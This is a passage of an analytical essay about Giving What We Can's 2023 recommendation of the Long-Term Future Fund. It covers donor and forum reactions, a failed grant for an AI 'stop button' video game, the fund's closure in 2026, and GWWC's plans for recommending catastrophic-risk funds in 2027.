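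James made the better argument about who should allocate the money. The Animal Welfare Fund could already give to The Humane League, and stop when it found something better. To justify reserving half the money for the campaigns, GWWC needed reason to think that the fund would otherwise give them too little. Its general criticisms of the fund do not show this. GWWC's point about donors with different views is stronger, but those donors could also give to The Humane League directly.

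The objection is weaker against the Risks and Resilience Fund. When a reader asked why GWWC needed its own funds, Hoeijmakers, Townsend and colleagues explained that the LTFF generally considered only people who applied to it, and that EA Funds did not use Longview's evaluations or its active search for projects. If GWWC had given all the money to the LTFF, probably little of it would have reached the larger organisations that Longview supported.

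## Reactions and what became of the recommendation (November 2023 to December 2026)

### First responses

Readers of GWWC's announcement mostly discussed animal welfare and hardly mentioned the LTFF, but some commented on the project as a whole. One reader, Peter, had expected "a rubber stamp on the EA ecosystem" that would do well on social media and attract donations. He changed his mind after seeing that GWWC had done a real evaluation and had not held back. He was probably reacting more to the decisions on Animal Charity Evaluators than to those on the LTFF, which he did not mention.

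Giv Effektivt, a Danish fundraising organisation, planned to expand from global health into other causes by the summer of 2024. Its representative told Giving What We Can that the evaluations would play an important role in its decisions about the expansion. GWWC had hoped for this kind of use, but such use also made mistakes more serious, because about ten days' work on a fund could now influence donors in other countries.

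Vasco Grilo, another reader, asked whether the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund should publish more of their reasons for making grants. He noted that the LTFF publicly explained only a tiny minority of its grants and almost never followed up on the results. Nobody answered him in the discussion. GWWC had asked the LTFF to record more of its reasoning, but donors would benefit directly only if the fund also published it.

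Animal Charity Evaluators wrote a long reply that accepted some of GWWC's criticisms and disputed others. The Happier Lives Institute also responded. The LTFF's managers do not appear to have responded publicly.

### A $100,000 video game

In 2024 a forum user called Nicolae looked up some of the projects the LTFF had supported. One was a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that will let people switch it off. The fund had given a small company, Lone Pine Games, $100,000 in July 2022 to develop and market it. Nearly two years later, Nicolae found no trace of the game outside EA Funds' own records.

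Nicolae thought the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives, and doubted that the game would have been worth $100,000 even if the company had finished it. Robert Miles had already explained the problem in two popular videos in 2017. Another reader pointed out that children's health was outside the LTFF's remit, but the comparison is still relevant to a donor choosing between the LTFF and a global health charity.

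The grant's main evaluator, a fund manager, replied that he would probably not make the grant again. He had approved it when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and he said most early-stage ventures like this produce nothing. He also objected to Nicolae's claim that donors expected analysis of GiveWell's standard. He told donors not to expect "any kind of rigorous analysis comparable to GiveWell's" from anyone funding work on the long-term future. He said those who wanted it should give to global health charities, although he expected those gifts to do far less good.

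A second manager said the average LTFF grant was about $40,000, while the average GiveWell grant was over $5 million, or at least 125 times as much. This manager guessed that GiveWell put well over 100 times as much work into each grant. If so, the two may have spent roughly similar effort per dollar, but a $40,000 grant was too small to justify much research.

One failed game is weak evidence against a fund that expected many failures. Nicolae reported finding "numerous other cases, many even worse", but did not identify them, and nobody drew a fair sample of the fund's grants. The managers had also approved the game when their threshold was 2.0, well below the 2.9 they were using by August 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about the grants GWWC expected new donations to support.

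The complaint about follow-up was more serious. Grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months, so it had some material for a review. One manager said the fund had commissioned retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results. These evaluations were presumably the outside investigations Zhang and Parikh had mentioned in August 2023. Sempere's review of much older grants remained the best public evidence on how often the LTFF's projects succeeded.

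### A fund GWWC turned down

GWWC did not evaluate any catastrophic risk funds in its second round, in November 2024, so the LTFF kept its recommendation. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* explains that GWWC chose evaluators partly by where its donors gave and partly by how likely it was to reach a justifiable conclusion in the time available. The second criterion makes sense for a small team, but it tends to postpone work on funds that are hard to evaluate, such as the LTFF.

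GWWC stopped recommending The Humane League's chicken campaigns because the evidence for them was out of date. It kept recommending the Animal Welfare Fund because it expected the quality of a grantmaker's work to change more slowly than a single charity's programme. The same assumption would justify continuing to recommend the LTFF, but the fund's high turnover of managers makes the assumption less plausible there.

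The evaluators GWWC did examine in 2024 included Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which aimed to support projects at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, reported errors and poorly justified assumptions in the fund's estimates that were serious enough that some projects might not have met that standard. The senior researcher who managed the fund had also left, and GWWC thought the fund's internal checks were too weak to guarantee that quality would be maintained. GWWC decided not to recommend the fund.

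A forum user called Huw contrasted this decision with GWWC's treatment of the LTFF. GWWC had rejected the Founders Pledge fund over specific flaws in its calculations, yet it recommended the LTFF despite conflicts of interest, limited access to information and its own lack of expertise. Huw had assumed, partly because of how GWWC presented its recommendations, that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators. Huw worried that uneven standards allowed more waste, or even fraud, in the riskier areas, and that donors would not notice the difference.

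| | LTFF (2023) | Founders Pledge's global health fund (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What GWWC could check | Scores and brief written reasons | Written estimates of cost-effectiveness |
| Main problems | Thin records and slow replies | Errors and weak assumptions in the estimates |
| Change of staff | Chair about to leave | Senior researcher had left |
| Main competitor | Emerging Challenges Fund | GiveWell |
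| GWWC's conclusion | No clearly better option | Could not show it was competitive with GiveWell |
| Decision | Recommended | Not recommended |

### The replies

Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, answered that GWWC wanted to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview, which might not mean choosing the most thoroughly researched option. Someone who thinks AI could cause a global disaster may reasonably prefer the LTFF to a malaria charity, even if GiveWell's research is much better. He also pointed out that GWWC's bar depended on the alternatives in each cause area, and that GWWC had said so in its reports.

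This explains both decisions. Donors to global health could choose GiveWell, so GWWC had little reason to recommend a fund with less reliable estimates. Donors concerned about catastrophic risks had no similar option. Requiring GiveWell's standard of evidence everywhere would have left them without a recommendation, and many of them would probably have given to the same funds anyway.

Townsend's answer is less convincing on how GWWC presented the results. GWWC put the LTFF and GiveWell's funds on the same list of recommendations, and donors had to read the reports to learn how much the evidence behind them differed. Another commenter suggested a small label for riskier options, with a link to an explanation. Townsend worried that warning labels could make a fund look worse than it was, and saw no easy fix. But a label could have described the evidence, for example "no reliable estimates of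 impact", without suggesting that the fund was bad.

Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's research director, doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could meet GWWC's standard in global health, because GWWC seemed to expect GiveWell's methods and level of certainty as well as equally good grants. His fund often made grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to young organisations, and he thought that spending more time on each would mean missing other promising ones. The LTFF's managers could have made the same argument for their own brief assessments.

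Aidan Whitfield, a GWWC researcher, replied that rough estimates were acceptable if they used cautious assumptions and still showed a project met the fund's standard. GWWC had checked three grants and found problems too often. Rosie Bettle, the researcher who had left the fund, asked why three checks of early calculations should count for more than what happened after the grants. Some of the organisations had gone on to win GiveWell's support, and she did not yet consider any of the grants a miss. Those later results are useful evidence, but Bettle was judging her own work and said it was too early to tell for many of the recent grants.

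A reader called Jason used a thought experiment to show how random errors can mislead a funder. Suppose 100 applications would each do about 10 units of good, and a funder has enough money for 16. The funder's estimates contain random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 3. If it chooses the 16 highest estimates, it will mostly pick applications it has overrated by at least 3 units, and will believe that its grants do 13 units or more. This does no harm if all the applications are equally good, but if they differ, some overrated projects will take the place of better ones.

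The LTFF was vulnerable to the same problem, because a single manager's score decided most applications. GWWC could look for mistakes in Founders Pledge's written estimates, but the LTFF's managers usually did not make such estimates. Huw's objection therefore has some force, because GWWC used the same relative bar for both funds even though Founders Pledge had given it more written work to criticise.

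GWWC told the commenters that its project put pressure on evaluators in every cause area to improve. If one of two funds improved and the other did not, GWWC would be less likely to recommend the second one next time. This could work well, but only if GWWC repeated its evaluations. It never re-evaluated the LTFF, so the fund did not risk losing its recommendation by ignoring the criticism and could not earn a better report by acting on it.

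### Three years on one evaluation

In 2025, Giving What We Can (GWWC) evaluated only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. It listed re-evaluating the LTFF, the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Animal Welfare Fund among its next priorities because it had last examined them in 2023. When Grilo asked why it did not evaluate all the funds in a cause area together, GWWC said it would like to, but its limited capacity and the difficulty of coordinating with several evaluators had prevented it.

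In the meantime, the Risks and Resilience Fund kept sending half its money to the LTFF. According to Giving What We Can's list of transfers, the LTFF received $725,474, £216,240 and €61,088 between early 2024 and July 2026, or roughly $1.1 million in total. The Emerging Challenges Fund received the same amounts. EA Funds' merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism community, delayed some of the LTFF's money until a large payment in December 2025.

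In 2023 the LTFF hoped to spend about $1 million a month, so the $1.1 million it received from GWWC's fund over two and a half years covered roughly one month of that budget. That figure excludes donations made directly to the LTFF because of GWWC's recommendation, and includes money from people who would have supported the LTFF anyway. The evaluation's effect on the LTFF's income could have been larger or smaller than $1.1 million.

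### The LTFF closes

Writing for EA Funds on 11 August 2026, Parikh announced that the LTFF's managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. He gave several reasons, but stressed that they were his own and that other managers might disagree with some.

When the LTFF began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 there were several large programmes, and funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought the field now needed people who could spot important, neglected ideas and act on them quickly more than it needed extra hours spent assessing applications. He and his colleagues also had other work they expected to be more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders assess and support projects together.

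Parikh was also frustrated by the legal and reputational constraints of working within CEA. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to politics. These took a lot of time and created risks for the charity, and he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way.

GWWC's two criticisms were not among his reasons. By then the fund also had about $3.7 million left, whereas in 2023 GWWC had counted the fund's shortage of money in its favour. The balance may mean that the managers' time and interest had become scarcer than donations. It does not by itself show that the fund had run out of good projects, because the managers were still considering applications.

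EA Funds could have given the LTFF's name to a new team, but Parikh decided against it because he thought the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and new managers had not earned its reputation. This reason is honest but awkward for GWWC's evaluation. GWWC had praised the fund's applicants and basic process, and had kept its recommendation for almost three years on the assumption that grantmakers change slowly. If the results depended mainly on individuals, GWWC needed to reassess the fund whenever important managers came or went.

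The managers planned to give away about $2.8 million of the balance themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Because Habryka ran the platform while also managing the LTFF, Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the money, which would have been up to $140,000. One commenter welcomed this but was more concerned about favouritism, since many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The remaining $0.9 million went to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund.

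### The successor

The Transformative AI Fund resembles the LTFF in many ways. Anyone can apply at any time, and most grants are for less than $150,000. It focuses on AI and supports work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time and was hiring a full-time colleague. Parikh is an adviser.

EA Funds' plans address both of GWWC's criticisms of the LTFF. It promised fast replies and quarterly reports with figures and explanations of representative grants, which would also partly meet Grilo's requests. It did not set a target for reply times, and warned that applicants might wait longer at first. It promised the first quarterly report by the end of 2026, but had apparently not published it by early December.

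Parikh agreed that dedicated staff helped process small grants, but doubted that full-time grantmakers would develop judgement as deep as that of part-timers like the LTFF's. The new fund may well be faster and better documented than the LTFF, but it will not necessarily choose better projects.

On its donor page *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can (GWWC) explained that its 2023 conclusion did not carry over to the new fund, which had different managers and a slightly different remit. GWWC lists the fund on its website without recommending it. It considered the seed money a positive signal, because the LTFF's managers could have spent it on their own grants. The seed money is only a mild endorsement, however, because Parikh also wanted to wind up the LTFF without significantly lowering its standards, and passing on a quarter of the balance made that easier.

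### GWWC's plans for 2027

Longview also decided to close the Emerging Challenges Fund, leaving GWWC without a lasting recommendation for catastrophic risks. GWWC's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that GWWC approached eight potential evaluators in 2026 and found only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, ready for an evaluation. GWWC hoped to have the results by December 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early that month.

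Even with a favourable result, the nuclear fund would not replace the two old funds, because nuclear policy addresses only one kind of catastrophe. GWWC does not expect to give it all the money that the Risks and Resilience Fund receives in the last quarter of 2026. GWWC plans more evaluations in early 2027, and EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund. If GWWC finds no fund it can rely on, its researchers expect to choose projects themselves with expert advice. They would then need the kind of specialised judgement that they had found difficult to assess at the LTFF.

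Donations that GWWC receives before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds, which both plan a final round of grants late that year. GWWC may hold later donations until it completes its 2027 evaluations, because it would rather wait than make a less informed choice. But waiting would make those donations less useful if early grants matter most. In its launch announcement, EA Funds cited an argument that the next 12 to 18 months would be especially important for building enough organisations to use the money expected from the AI industry.

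For donors who do not want to wait, Giving What We Can suggests the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, but does not yet recommend any of them. In 2023 it hoped to evaluate the Founders Pledge fund the following year, but still has not done so. In the 2023 question session with Hoeijmakers and colleagues, Jason warned that donors might draw the wrong conclusion from an organisation's absence from Giving What We Can's list.
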